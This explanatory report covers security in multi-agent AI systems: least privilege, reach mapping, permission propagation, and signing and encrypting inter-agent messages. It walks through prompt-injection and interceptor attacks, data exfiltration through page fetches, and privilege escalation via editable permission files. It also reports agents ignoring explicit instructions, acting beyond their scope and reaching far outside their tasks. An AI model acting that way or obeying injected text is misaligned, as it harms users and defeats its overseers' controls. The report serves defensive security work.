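# Security hazards of AI agents with separate permissions and insecure communication

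## What the agents, permissions and channels are

In a multi-agent AI system, several language models, each with its own tools and access to data, divide a task and pass the results to one another. One might read incoming email, another query a database, and another release new software. Designers can limit each model's permissions to what its job requires, and a reviewer who checks the models one at a time may find nothing wrong. But the models exchange text, and the text a model receives affects what it does. An email from a stranger can therefore influence a program that the stranger has no right to use.

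On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released guidance on AI agent systems with the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The law firm Reed Smith explains in *Interagency AI agent guidance risks and best practices* that the guidance concerns systems whose agents each have their own model, tools, permissions, data sources and memory. According to the announcement, the autonomy and interconnectedness of these systems bring new risks, including privilege escalation, or gaining powers that nobody granted.

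### Agents, harnesses and permissions

A language model alone only produces text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop and lets it take actions through tools, such as a web browser, a file editor or a database client. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps in this loop. The model receives a task and descriptions of the available tools. To use a tool, it outputs a tool call, a short structured text that names the tool and supplies the inputs. The harness, the software around the model, carries out the call and adds the result to what the model reads next. The model may then make another call, and a session can run to hundreds of rounds.

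The model acts on files and servers only by producing requests, which the harness (or some service behind it) carries out or rejects. A permission is an action that the system will carry out when a given agent requests it. Reading a certain mailbox and deleting from it are separate permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly distinguished permission to read from permission to write in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial that still supplies much of the field's vocabulary.

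Instructions do not change an agent's permissions. An agent told never to delete anything may still do so if its permissions allow it. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and in 38 of them the model had ignored an explicit instruction. Many agents also start with far more permissions than their task needs. An agent running on a person's own computer usually has that person's privileges, so a coding agent asked to fix one small program can often open every file its owner can. One agent in the collection was asked to find a file within a project and searched its owner's entire home directory.

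### How agents pass work to one another

The simplest way for agents to communicate is a direct message, where one agent's output becomes part of another's input. Often one agent, the orchestrator, divides a task among sub-agents, which may assign parts of their work to others (Muruaga, 2026, *Bounded Agents*). Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, gained this arrangement in February 2026. Its lead agent assigns research, debugging and building to teammates that work in parallel (Osmani, 2026, *Claude Code Swarms*). Delegation means giving another agent a task together with the authority to carry it out.

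Agents also exchange work without messaging each other. One agent saves a file to a shared folder, and another opens it the next day. One updates a customer's record in a database, and another reads it before answering the customer. Agents also store notes on what they have found in shared memory, and the harness later gives those notes to whichever agent has a related task.

All of these are channels. A channel is anything that one agent can write and another can read, whatever its purpose. Designers never meant some channels to carry anything between agents. A typical example is a cache of downloaded software packages that one agent fills and another installs from. Long before language models, Saltzer and Schroeder warned that every mechanism that users share is "a potential information path between users" and may compromise security without anyone intending it.

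Two open standards carry much of the deliberate traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* compares it to USB-C, a single plug that fits many devices. The owner of a calendar or database sets up an MCP server for it, and any harness that supports the protocol can then send that server tool calls. A sample call in the July 2026 version, announced in Model Context Protocol (2026), names the tool "search" and supplies one input, "otters".

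The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to other agents. Each agent publishes an agent card that lists its abilities and address. Another agent can look up the card and delegate a task based on it, without a person arranging the handover (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack*, 2026).

Both standards have spread quickly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 950 MCP servers in the directory for its Claude models, and the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports production use of A2A in supply chains, financial services, insurance and IT operations. Both standards have features for proving identity and checking authority, but they also make connecting easy. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, engineers before A2A had to write custom code for every pair of agents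 built on different frameworks. That extra work presumably kept some agents from being connected.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stretch of text. Prompt injection is text in that material that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example from recruitment. A recruiter's system uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model does. This is an indirect prompt injection because the candidate has no access to the system and only writes text that the system later processes.

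The weakness arises because a model predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks one part as orders and the rest as data. Databases had a comparable flaw for years, which engineers fixed by keeping commands and data strictly apart. David C thinks it quite possible that language models will never allow the same fix. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* instead describes the problem as a kind of social engineering, in which a third party misleads the model much as a phishing email misleads a person. On either description, the damage depends on the agent's permissions. A model without tools that follows an injected instruction writes a bad answer. If the model has tools, the worst case, according to David C, is whatever the attacker could do with direct access to them.

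David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase adapts a term from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which recounts what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on which features of the programming language people used. The staff gave it a licence to write files in a system directory so that it could update the statistics file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for that directory, and the billing information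 was lost.

The customer had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and it used that right for the customer. Nothing had malfunctioned. A program is a confused deputy when someone gets it to use its legitimate authority to do something they lack the authority to do themselves. Hardy traced the problem to "authority stemming from two sources". The compiler had permission from the staff as well as the customer's own rights, and when it asked to open a file, it could not specify which one it was relying on.

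Hardy considered the obvious patches and found them inadequate. A check for the billing file's name would leave the other sensitive files in the directory exposed, and a ban on the whole directory would block people with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare did add a way for the compiler to declare which of two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy also observed that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct at first and became wrong when somebody gave the compiler a new permission. To notice the problem, the staff would have had to examine every case where the compiler wrote a file.

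Like the compiler, an agent has its own permissions and takes requests from elsewhere. It is easier to mislead than the compiler because it reads whole documents, and any sentence in them may change what it does. The customer at Tymshare could influence the compiler's choice of file only by supplying a file name.

### Least privilege

An old safeguard against programs misusing their authority is to give them less of it. Saltzer and Schroeder called this the principle of least privilege: every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The principle limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the interactions among privileged programs, so there are fewer programs to audit after a misuse. Tymshare's compiler broke this rule because it needed to write only one file but had permission to write to a whole directory.

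Designers of multi-agent systems apply the principle when they give each agent separate permissions. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* explains that an attacker needs both a source, meaning a way to influence the system, and a sink, meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. If the agent that reads strangers' email cannot send anything out, and the agent that sends things out never opens strangers' email, no single agent has both. Muruaga similarly argues that an agent without an external communication tool cannot send documents out, whatever text an attacker gets into its context.

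### Four agents with eight permissions

Suppose a small company runs four agents on this plan. Reader monitors the web and the company's incoming mail. Analyst answers questions about customers. Builder writes software and saves the source code in the company's code repository. Operator deploys that software (puts new versions into service) and writes to people outside the company.

| Agent | Permissions | Sends messages to |
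|---|---|---|
| Reader | Fetch web pages; read a mailbox | Analyst, Builder |
| Analyst | Query the customer database; read a shared folder | Operator |
| Builder | Write to the code repository; write to the shared folder | Operator |
| Operator | Deploy software; send external email | None |

Each of the four agents has two permissions, and each row of the table looks reasonable on its own. Reader receives text from anyone but cannot change anything or send anything outside the company. Analyst can read confidential records but cannot send them out. Operator can write to anyone but cannot open the customer database. Four message links connect the agents. Builder also writes to a shared folder that Analyst reads from, a channel the last column omits.

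The links between agents weaken the containment. Suppose a stranger emails a request for a customer's details, and Reader includes the request in its summary for Analyst. Analyst has permission to look up the details, and the request comes from an agent it normally works with, so it looks them up and passes them to Operator, which has permission to send them to the stranger. All three agents have stayed within their permissions, but the stranger, who had none, now has the data. Any of the three models could still refuse, but the safety of the customer records now depends on how a model responds to text, and the separate permissions were meant to prevent that dependence.

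The reach of an agent, or of a source of text, is the set of permissions it can bring into use, directly or through other agents. The table lists two permissions for Reader, but its reach is larger.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, argued that an agent that is harmless in isolation may leak secrets or break policy once an untrusted peer sends it messages. They were chiefly concerned with agents that belong to different organisations and have no common authority to vouch for them. Their position paper relies largely on scenarios. Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested 14 forms of injection on a system of six agents modelled on those in commercial use. Even with guardrails written into their prompts, four of the six agents could be made to take at least one action outside their assigned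 scope. Injections delivered through tool output succeeded in 43 percent of attempts. These results come from a single system, and other models might do better or worse, but they give good reason to doubt that written instructions will keep each agent to its own job.

### Three routes to harm

In unsafe communication, as with the stranger's email, an agent acts on a message when it should not. Someone may have forged or altered the message, or another agent may have accurately relayed a request from a person who had no right to make it. The last case is harder to deal with because the message really does come from the agent named as its sender.

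An agent with overly broad access to files and databases can cause harm even when no message is involved. Analyst may need one customer's record to answer a question, while its permission covers every customer. Of the 207 reports in which Zhong and colleagues found actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 42 percent involved harm outside the project that the agent was working on. Attackers were seldom involved. Across all 290 reports, the model took a wrong action on its own in 130 and followed an injected instruction in 21. Harm that an agent causes without a trigger from an attacker is a no-adversary failure, and by these figures such failures account for most of the trouble with files. The figures probably understate attacks somewhat, because they rest on public reports, and people notice and report a wiped disk more readily than a theft. The reports also concern agents on users' own machines,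 most of them coding agents, so they are weak evidence of how often a team of agents goes wrong.

The remaining route is through changes to code or permissions. Some files, records and programs are authority-setting items, meaning that their content determines what an agent may do. Builder can write to the code repository. If the repository also holds the harness's own code or the file that lists each agent's permissions, Builder may be able to use its write permission to grant all the others. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the difficulty by asking whether there is any way that a user named O'Hara could access file X. Answering this requires checking whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara may change the record of who has access, whether O'Hara may change who may change that record, and so on upward. The same questions apply to the four agents, and until the company has answered them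 for Builder, the table describes only the permissions that the agents started with.

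## Mapping what each agent can reach

### One agent or several

A company can avoid channels between agents by using a single agent. In *Building agents* (Anthropic, October 2026), Diane Sarkis recommends this to many of the businesses that build on Anthropic's models. Large firms often let each department build its own subagent and then add an orchestrator on top, so the system copies the organisation chart. In Anthropic's comparisons across several business deployments, a single agent that loaded instructions and tool descriptions only when it needed them frequently did better work, often faster and more cheaply. One customer found that a single agent ran about twice as fast as its multi-agent system. *Building agents* also reports that details get lost between subagents and that some companies have hundreds of overlapping subagents with no clear owner.

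The evidence is limited because the customers are unnamed and, as KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German trade-press report, notes, the article also advertises Anthropic's own migration tools. In one of the article's examples, a merged support agent became faster but began answering a question about delivery dates itself when it should have consulted the shipping specialist. However, other tests had results similar to Anthropic's. According to KIberblick, Vals AI found in early October that teams of agents did hardly any better than single agents and cost much more.

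All of this concerns quality, cost and speed. Merging also creates a security risk, because the agent that reads strangers' text now has every powerful permission and can misuse any of them if it is misled. Sarkis lists "modular permissioning" among the things subagents do well, but none of the article's three conditions for keeping subagents concerns permissions. Those conditions are an overfull context, parallel tasks that benefit from a fresh start, and more tools or conflicting instructions than one agent can handle. A company that applied them literally could merge the agent that reads its incoming mail with the one that deploys its software, as long as the merged agent performed well.

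Separate agents need channels to communicate. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation among agents, using several agents allows specialisation, but a faulty or hostile result from one can cascade through the others. Even a simple arrangement has this problem. In Claude Code, each subagent has its own context, tools and permissions, and returns only a summary to the main agent, according to Anthropic's documentation. If a subagent reads a hostile web page, the main agent never sees the page, but it receives a summary written under the page's influence. Separation helps to the extent that designers restrict what the agents can pass to each other, and a number or a choice from a fixed list is far more restrictive than a free-text summary.

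### A team of 1,000 agents

Some tasks are too large for one agent. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had a team of 1,000 agents, one leader and 999 helpers, write a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They finished in 28.7 hours.

Each agent worked in an isolated sandbox on its own lightweight virtual machine, with a command line and a file editor but no internet access. The sandbox could connect only to a gateway, which passed requests to the model, a shared code repository and a shared database. Agents wrote in their own branches of the repository and submitted finished proofs to the main branch, where a grader checked them. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions offline. The agents had separate machines partly because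 of capacity limits. In earlier runs with 100 agents on one machine, Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

Despite the sandboxes, the agents could read each other's text. They used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work, so a bad note from one could have misled many others. They were much better protected from outsiders, who could not send them text during the run. The agents also could not browse the web or send email, so one that went wrong could have spoiled the proof but had few ways to harm anyone else. An ordinary company can seldom copy this arrangement in full, because its agents have to read mail, look up customers and write to people. It has to work out which of those actions a stranger's text could influence.

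### Listing the agents and channels

The review starts with an inventory of the whole system because a group of agents may have dangerous capabilities that no single member has, as the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out.

*Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) formally describes a multi-agent system, and this description can serve as a first draft of the inventory. It records each agent's model, role instructions and tools, the agents it may receive messages from and send messages to, and any memory or environment the agents share. A security review needs two more entries.

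An agent's reach depends on its credentials, the keys or passwords by which other services recognise it, as well as on its list of tools. For example, a tool called "look up order" may log in with an account that can also delete orders. The map should also include every place where an outsider can put text, such as web pages and incoming mail. The customer database is easier to overlook, but customers typed some of its contents, and Analyst reads it.

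Once the inventory is complete, the reviewer draws an arrow from one agent to another wherever the first agent's output can influence the second. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, gives an exact rule for shared resources: an arrow runs from agent U to agent V if U has permission to write something that V has permission to read. Messages also create arrows, even if the receiving agent has instructions to be careful, because most existing frameworks, as He and colleagues found, let agents act on incoming messages without verifying them.

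The map of the four-agent company has five arrows. Four represent message links, and the fifth runs from Builder to Analyst for the shared folder. The arrow from Builder to Operator represents two channels, because Operator receives Builder's messages and also deploys the code that Builder saves in the repository. The company would have to deal with both channels to remove that arrow.

When many agents share a resource, the map is easier to draw if the resource has its own node. If all 1,000 agents in Anthropic's experiment could read and write the same notes database, a map of agents alone would need 999,000 arrows, one for every ordered pair. With the database as a node, the map needs only 2,000 arrows, 1,000 leading in and 1,000 leading out.

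### Unplanned channels

The shared folder is an unplanned channel if the designers meant it only for storage. Anyone applying Parisel's rule will find such a folder even if nobody remembers it, because the rule works from permissions rather than from the designers' diagram of who is supposed to talk to whom, which usually shows message links and omits storage. Even He and colleagues, who list shared memory as a component of these systems, exclude it from their analysis of vulnerabilities because its design varies so much between systems.

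The rule can still miss a channel when a permission's name doesn't make clear everything the permission allows. For example, an agent with permission to install software packages can change the package cache as well as read from it. If the agent requests a package that the cache lacks, the cache downloads and keeps a copy, which another agent may then install. The first agent has changed what another agent will read without being given permission to write to anything. In one incident, agents used a package service as a message board. A reviewer therefore needs to check what each permission lets an agent change, including changes that a service makes on the agent's behalf.

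Some channels run outside the company's own systems. Suppose the software Operator deploys includes the company's public website. Reader can fetch web pages, so Operator can now influence Reader, and the map needs a sixth arrow, from Operator to Reader. Without this arrow, a mistake by Operator can trigger the use of only Operator's own two permissions. The new arrow completes a loop through all four agents, so a mistake by any of them could spread to the rest.

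### Calculating reach

To calculate the reach of a source of text, the reviewer starts with the agents that read it, adds every agent that an arrow leads to from those, and repeats this until no new agents appear. The source's reach is the combined permissions of all these agents. In symbols, if P(v) is the set of permissions of agent v, the reach of a source s is the union of P(v) over every agent v reachable from s by following arrows. A computer follows each arrow at most once, so even a large map takes little time.

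In this example, which leaves out the public website, Reader fetches a hostile web page. Arrows lead from Reader to Analyst and Builder, and from both to Operator, so the page reaches all four agents and all eight permissions. It would have reached the same eight permissions if the company had built a single agent. At this stage, separation has given the company only some extra models that might refuse a bad request and some places to add checks.

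To put the customer database out of reach, the company must both cut the link from Reader to Analyst, which can open the customer records, and remove Analyst's access to the shared folder. Cutting the link alone changes nothing, because Reader still influences Builder, Builder writes to the folder, and Analyst reads it. After both changes, six permissions remain reachable, two each for Reader, Builder and Operator.

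The company can instead keep every channel and put a gate on each of the two arrows into Operator. A gate is an enforcement point, ordinary software outside the model that allows or refuses each action. If the gates allow only requests that the web page could not have caused, the page can reach Reader, Analyst and Builder but not Operator, and the total is again six.

| Change to the system | Permissions the web page can reach | Permissions out of its reach |
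|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 8 | None |
| Cut Reader to Analyst | 8 of 8 | None |
| Cut Reader to Analyst and remove Analyst's access to the folder | 6 of 7 | Query the customer database |
| Gate both arrows into Operator | 6 of 8 | Deploy software; send external email |
| Cut only Reader to Builder | 6 of 8 | Write to the repository; write to the folder |

The last three rows have the same total, but cutting only Reader to Builder is the worst of them for the company's customers, because the page can still reach both the database and external email, which together are enough to leak the records. A useful review therefore covers combinations like this as well as totals. Parisel's method flags agents that can influence one another and whose permissions are dangerous only in combination, for example when one can request access to something and another can approve it.

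The reviewer also has to repeat the calculation for every other source of text. A hostile entry in a customer's own record enters through Analyst and passes to Operator, so it reaches four permissions, again including the database and external email. None of the cuts to Reader's links affects this path, but the gates reduce its reach to Analyst's two permissions, so gating Operator is the better choice on this map.

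*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) recommends three separate graphs: who can deliver messages to whom, who can authorise an action, and who can request it. An agent may forward the news that a manager has approved a payment without having the right to approve or trigger the payment itself. In the four-agent company, Analyst can deliver a message to Operator, but the map gives it no right to authorise an email to a stranger. If the gate requires proof of approval from someone entitled to give it, it will not let the email through on Analyst's message alone.

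*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) also uses a graph, but its arrows show what the system permits. For example, user A has an arrow to A's own calendar but not to B's. The company can compare such a graph with the reach map to list what it needs to fix. The stranger who wrote the web page is entitled to none of the eight permissions, so every permission the page can reach belongs on the list.

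### Replies that carry data out

The calculation so far treats messages as one-way, but in practice agents answer each other. Parisel counts every direct link between agents as two-way, because an agent that delegates a task gets back results, files or tool output, any of which can influence it. On that assumption, the company's two cuts achieve much less. Reader still influences Builder, Builder influences Operator, and Operator's replies influence Analyst. All seven remaining permissions, including the customer database, are therefore within Reader's reach.

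Replies can also carry confidential data out of the company. Suppose the company has gated both arrows into Operator and the gates work perfectly, so the web page cannot trigger an external email. The page can still mislead Reader into asking Analyst about a customer, and Analyst looks up the record and replies with the customer's details. Reader cannot send email, but it can fetch web pages, which the table lists as a reading permission. Fetching a page sends a request to whoever runs the site, and the requested address can contain the customer's details.

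A count of permissions does not show this leak, because the total is still six. To find it, the reviewer must also search from the confidential data, following the arrows outward and stopping at any permission that sends something outside, whatever that permission is called. The company could fix the leak by limiting Analyst's replies to a few fixed answers, such as whether an order has shipped. It could also let Reader fetch only from a list of approved sites, though that would make Reader much less useful for monitoring the web.

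### Maps with too many arrows

In a company with hundreds of agents, almost everything may connect to almost everything else. Parisel's answer is to keep only the arrows that could matter most, using a distance between permissions. The method arranges the company's resources as a tree, with the whole company at the top, departments below it and teams below those. For permissions over two different resources, the distance is

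d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the smallest part of the company that contains both resources, and F is a factor between 1 and 2 that rises with the sensitivity of what is involved. If the resources lie in different departments, D is 0 and the distance is between 0.5 and 1. If they lie in different teams of one department, D is 1 and the distance is between 0.125 and 0.25. However sensitive the resources, a pair within one department never scores as high as a pair that spans two.

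An arrow between two directly linked agents stays on the map if the largest distance between a permission of one and a permission of the other meets a threshold the company chooses. A threshold of 0.5 keeps only the arrows between agents whose combined permissions span departments.

Removing arrows below a threshold is a sensible way to decide which ones to examine first, but it is risky to conclude from the result that an agent is harmless. Suppose an engineering agent reads the web and can message a second engineering agent, which can message an agent in finance. At a threshold of 0.5, the arrow between the two engineering agents disappears, and so does the path from the web to finance, even though the first agent can still message the second. The safe threshold for calculating reach is zero, which keeps every arrow.

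### When agents can pass permissions on

Everything so far assumes that permissions stay as the inventory lists them. If Builder can edit the file that lists each agent's permissions, the map may change while the agents are working. The question is then whether an agent could ever obtain a given permission through some sequence of allowed changes.

Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman studied this question in 1976. Their model is a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing that it might act on. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over that thing. The table can change only through a fixed list of commands. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if so, adds or deletes rights, or creates or removes a row or column. For example, one command might let the owner of a file give anyone else the right to read it.

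As long as nobody can create new agents or resources, a program can always determine whether an agent could gain a given permission. A simplified table for the four-agent company, with a row for each agent and a column for each permission, has 32 cells, eight of which are filled at the start. If commands can only add permissions, they can fill at most 24 more. The program applies every command it can until nothing changes, then checks whether Reader has gained, for example, permission to deploy software. If commands can also delete permissions, the program can search all 2^32 possible states of the table, about 4.3 billion.

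If Builder may create helper agents, each helper may create another, and helpers gain or lose permissions depending on what their neighbours have, then the table can grow without limit and the search may never end. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no better method can work in every case. With suitable commands, the table can imitate any computer program, using the new rows as memory, so that a certain right appears in a new cell if and only if the program halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will halt. The question of whether a right will spread is therefore undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer it for every table and every list of commands.

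The proof covers all possible lists of commands together, but many particular lists are easy to analyse. The take-grant model, a well-known example, represents the system as a graph in which arrows stand for rights, and allows only four kinds of change. An agent with a "take" right over another may copy any right the other has. An agent with a "grant" right over another may give it any right of its own. Agents may also create new nodes and remove their own rights.

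Suppose Builder can read the store where Operator keeps its keys and write to the store where Reader keeps its keys. This amounts to a take right over Operator and a grant right over Reader. Operator has the right to send through the mail server, so Builder can take that right from Operator and grant it to Reader. The rules allow both steps, after which Reader, the agent that reads strangers' text, can send mail to anyone.

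Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder showed in 1977 that the time needed to answer the question in this model grows only in proportion to the size of the graph. When every node is an agent that can act, one agent can obtain another's right if a chain of take and grant arrows connects them, whichever way the arrows point, so a program only has to check whether a chain exists. For example, Builder's take right over Operator lets rights flow to Builder, but they can also flow back. Operator creates a new node over which it has take and grant rights. Builder takes the grant right over that node from Operator and uses it to give the node Builder's right to write to the repository. Operator then takes that right from the node.

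The argument assumes that both agents cooperate. For agents that the same text may have misled, a cautious reviewer should assume so too.

A company can thus calculate in advance what each agent can reach if its rules for passing on permissions are simple, but it may have no way to do so if agents can create helpers under elaborate rules. When the rules are too complicated to analyse, a reviewer can make the cruder assumption that any agent able to edit the permissions file has every permission the file can give. The reviewer would then treat Builder as having at least all eight permissions.

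### Possible and likely influence

An arrow means that one agent could influence another, but it does not show how likely that is. Parisel states that a path on the map is not evidence that data has flowed along it or that one agent can command another. A map of the six-agent system that Nandy tested would have looked the same whether injections succeeded in 1 percent or 99 percent of attempts.

Multiplying success rates along a path can underestimate the risk. If a hostile text had a 40 percent chance of getting past each of two agents, and the chances were independent, it would get past both 16 percent of the time. But if the agents run on the same model, a text that gets past one is likely to get past the other, so the true figure might be close to 40 percent. An attacker can also raise the chance of success by trying again.

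Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. According to Anthropic, better safeguards and training have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the potential damage grows as agents become more capable. By May 2026, Claude routinely had enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused outright a year earlier. An agent's reach measures only the potential damage, and only roughly, because it gives permission to read a folder the same weight as permission to deploy software.

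A record of what agents do can supplement the map. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes a system that builds a graph while the agents run. In its example, a user asks a text-message agent to read a new message, and the graph starts with two nodes, the user and that agent. The message contains an instruction to remove an app. When the agent forwards this instruction to a second agent that manages the phone's settings, the graph gains a third node and a second arrow. A map drawn beforehand would have shown that the message could reach the settings, but the graph records the forwarding as it happens, in time for an enforcement point to refuse the action.

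Neither graph shows which sentence in an agent's input led to which sentence in its output. Ko and colleagues explain that conventional software can label a piece of data and keep the label attached as the data moves, but a language model mixes everything it reads, so the labels are lost. Anyone drawing a cautious map therefore has to assume that anything an agent has read may affect anything it writes. This assumption exaggerates the reach of most text and is the main reason maps of real systems tend to look alarming.

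The map can also go out of date. Ko and colleagues describe groups of agents that form for one task and then dissolve, sometimes with members that nobody has vetted. When agents find each other through published agent cards, they can form connections that no person set up. The company has to either recalculate reach whenever an agent, credential or channel changes, or have the harness block connections missing from the map.

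## Securing the messages between agents

The reach calculation assumes that every message comes from the agent named as its sender and arrives unchanged. If a stranger can send Operator a message in Builder's name, the stranger reaches both of Operator's permissions without misleading any other agent. On the map, this adds an arrow from outside the company directly to Operator, the agent that deploys software.

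How easily an outsider can read or change a message depends on where the agents run. If they all share one process on one computer, messages stay in that computer's memory, and an outsider would have to break into the machine to reach them. Agents on separate machines, or in different companies, send messages across networks and through queues, gateways and logs, where other people and programs may be able to read or change them.

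### Six problems in transit

| Problem | In the four-agent company | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Someone on the network copies a customer's details on their way from Analyst to Operator | Encryption |
| Alteration | Someone changes the recipient's address in Analyst's request for an email | Encryption with an integrity check; signature |
| Forged sender | Another program asks Operator to deploy software in Builder's name | Mutual TLS; signature |
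| Replay | Someone resends Builder's old request to deploy version 12 after version 13 has fixed a security flaw | Nonce, expiry time and task identifier |
| Blocking | Builder's request to withdraw a faulty version never reaches Operator | Acknowledgements; a safe default when no message arrives |
| False directory entry | Builder looks up Operator's address and gets a stranger's | Signed agent card; controlled registry |

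### An interceptor between agents

He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, measured the effects of altering messages between agents. They placed a language model between one agent and the rest of its team. The model intercepted messages sent to that agent and replaced them with its own, which it adjusted after each exchange. It had information about the team's task but not about how the team was organised, and it could not tamper with the other agents or their tools.

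The teams had three to six agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and each team was built with one of two common frameworks, AutoGen or Camel. They answered biology and physics questions and wrote short programs. In half of the tests the interceptor tried to make the team refuse its task, and in the other half it tried to make the team produce a particular wrong result, such as a program with an extra function that scanned the user's file names. Its success rate ranged from 40.7 to 99.3 percent across 64 combinations of framework, team layout, task and goal.

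The attack's success depended heavily on how the agents were connected. On biology questions in AutoGen, the interceptor got its chosen wrong answer 93.1 percent of the time when the agents worked in a chain, each hearing only from the one before. When all three agents could talk to each other, the figure fell to 43.9 percent, probably because the honest agents could object. But it rose to 95.3 percent when the interceptor altered the messages to the last speaker instead of the second.

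The researchers also tested two systems that imitate a software company. MetaGPT, which works as a chain and has no step for catching errors, produced the unwanted code in at least 75.7 percent of attempts, whichever agent the interceptor targeted. In ChatDev, the interceptor succeeded 45.4 to 69.3 percent of the time against the agents involved in writing the code, but never against those playing the chief executive and chief product officer. ChatDev fixes the goal and output of each phase of work, which left those two agents little room to pass on anything else.

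GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the percentages are out of date. He et al. found that agents with stronger models resisted better, but interceptors with stronger models did more damage, so the two effects might cancel out if both sides use newer models. The design flaw doesn't depend on the model. No software in these systems checked whether a message had been changed in transit, so the only defence was the agent's own judgement of the text. The study didn't test such a check. It also assumed the interceptor was already in place, so it didn't measure how often an attacker could get into that position.

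### Encryption and signatures

Transport Layer Security (TLS), which also protects ordinary web traffic, prevents outsiders from reading or altering messages on a single connection. The two computers agree on secret keys that a listener cannot work out. They then encrypt everything they send and attach a check value to each piece, so any change makes the check fail.

The computer that receives the connection also proves its identity. It presents a certificate, in which an organisation that both sides trust vouches for the computer's public key, and shows that it holds the matching private key. The computer that opens the connection usually offers weaker proof, such as a bearer token, which works for anyone who has a copy. In mutual TLS, both sides present certificates. *Integrate with A2A*, from the documentation of certified, a tool that adds mutual TLS to A2A, explains that each agent then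 knows the other's verified identity before they exchange any messages. To pose as Builder, an outsider would need Builder's private key, which never crosses the network.

TLS stops protecting a message at the end of the connection. If Builder's request waits in a queue before Operator collects it, whoever runs the queue can read and change it. A digital signature stays with the message. Builder's harness condenses the message into a short digest and uses Builder's private key to compute a signature from it. Operator's harness uses Builder's public key to check that the signature matches the message it received. If anyone has changed even one character, the digest differs and the check fails. The signature does not hide the message, so the company still needs encryption.

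The harness should keep the private key where the model cannot read it, since misleading text might otherwise get the model to reveal the key. Both harnesses also have to process exactly the same characters. The same structured message can list its fields in a different order or contain extra spaces, so each harness first puts it into a standard form.

### A message envelope

A signature alone does not prevent replay, because a copy of a signed message also has a valid signature. So the sending harness wraps each request in an envelope, a set of fields that the receiving harness checks before the model sees the request. This is the envelope for Builder's request to deploy version 12:

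| Field | Value | Check by Operator's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Format version | 2 | Does Operator still accept this format? |
| Sender | Builder | Whose public key should fit the signature? |
| Recipient | Operator, live system | Is the message meant for this agent? |
| Task | Release 481 | Is the task open, and does it still need a deployment? |
| Request | Deploy version 12, plus a digest of its code | Does the code in the repository match the digest? |
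| Nonce | A random number that Builder uses only once | Has Operator seen this number before? |
| Issued and expires | 14:00 and 14:05 | Is the current time between the two? |
| Signature | Computed from all the fields above | Does it fit the message and the sender's key? |

Some of the fields deal with problems other than replay. The recipient field prevents someone from sending the live system a request meant for a test system. The code digest prevents changes made to the repository after the request from being deployed. The format version prevents an attacker from using an older format with fewer checks.

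Suppose Operator receives the request at 14:01, deploys version 12 and records the nonce. At 14:03 an attacker sends an exact copy. The copy has a valid signature and the correct recipient, and it has not expired, but the harness rejects it because its nonce is already on Operator's list. If the attacker replaced the nonce with a new one, the signature would no longer be valid.

The expiry time keeps that list short, because Operator rejects expired messages anyway and can delete their nonces. At 20 requests a minute, each valid for five minutes, the list holds about 100 nonces. The expiry time also protects against someone who intercepts a message and delivers it the next day. Operator has never seen that message's nonce, so the nonce check alone would let it through. The two machines' clocks must roughly agree, and the list must survive a restart. The harness must also look up and record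 each nonce in a single step, or two copies of a message that arrive together could both pass.

Requests can be repeated without an attacker. If Operator deploys version 12 but the connection fails before it can reply, Builder's harness may send a new request with a new nonce and expiry time. Both are valid, so only the task field shows that release 481 has already been deployed. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) describes a change that makes this more likely for tool calls over the web. Since the July 2026 version, a broken response stream loses the request, and the client has to resend it as a new request with a new identifier.

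### Blocked messages

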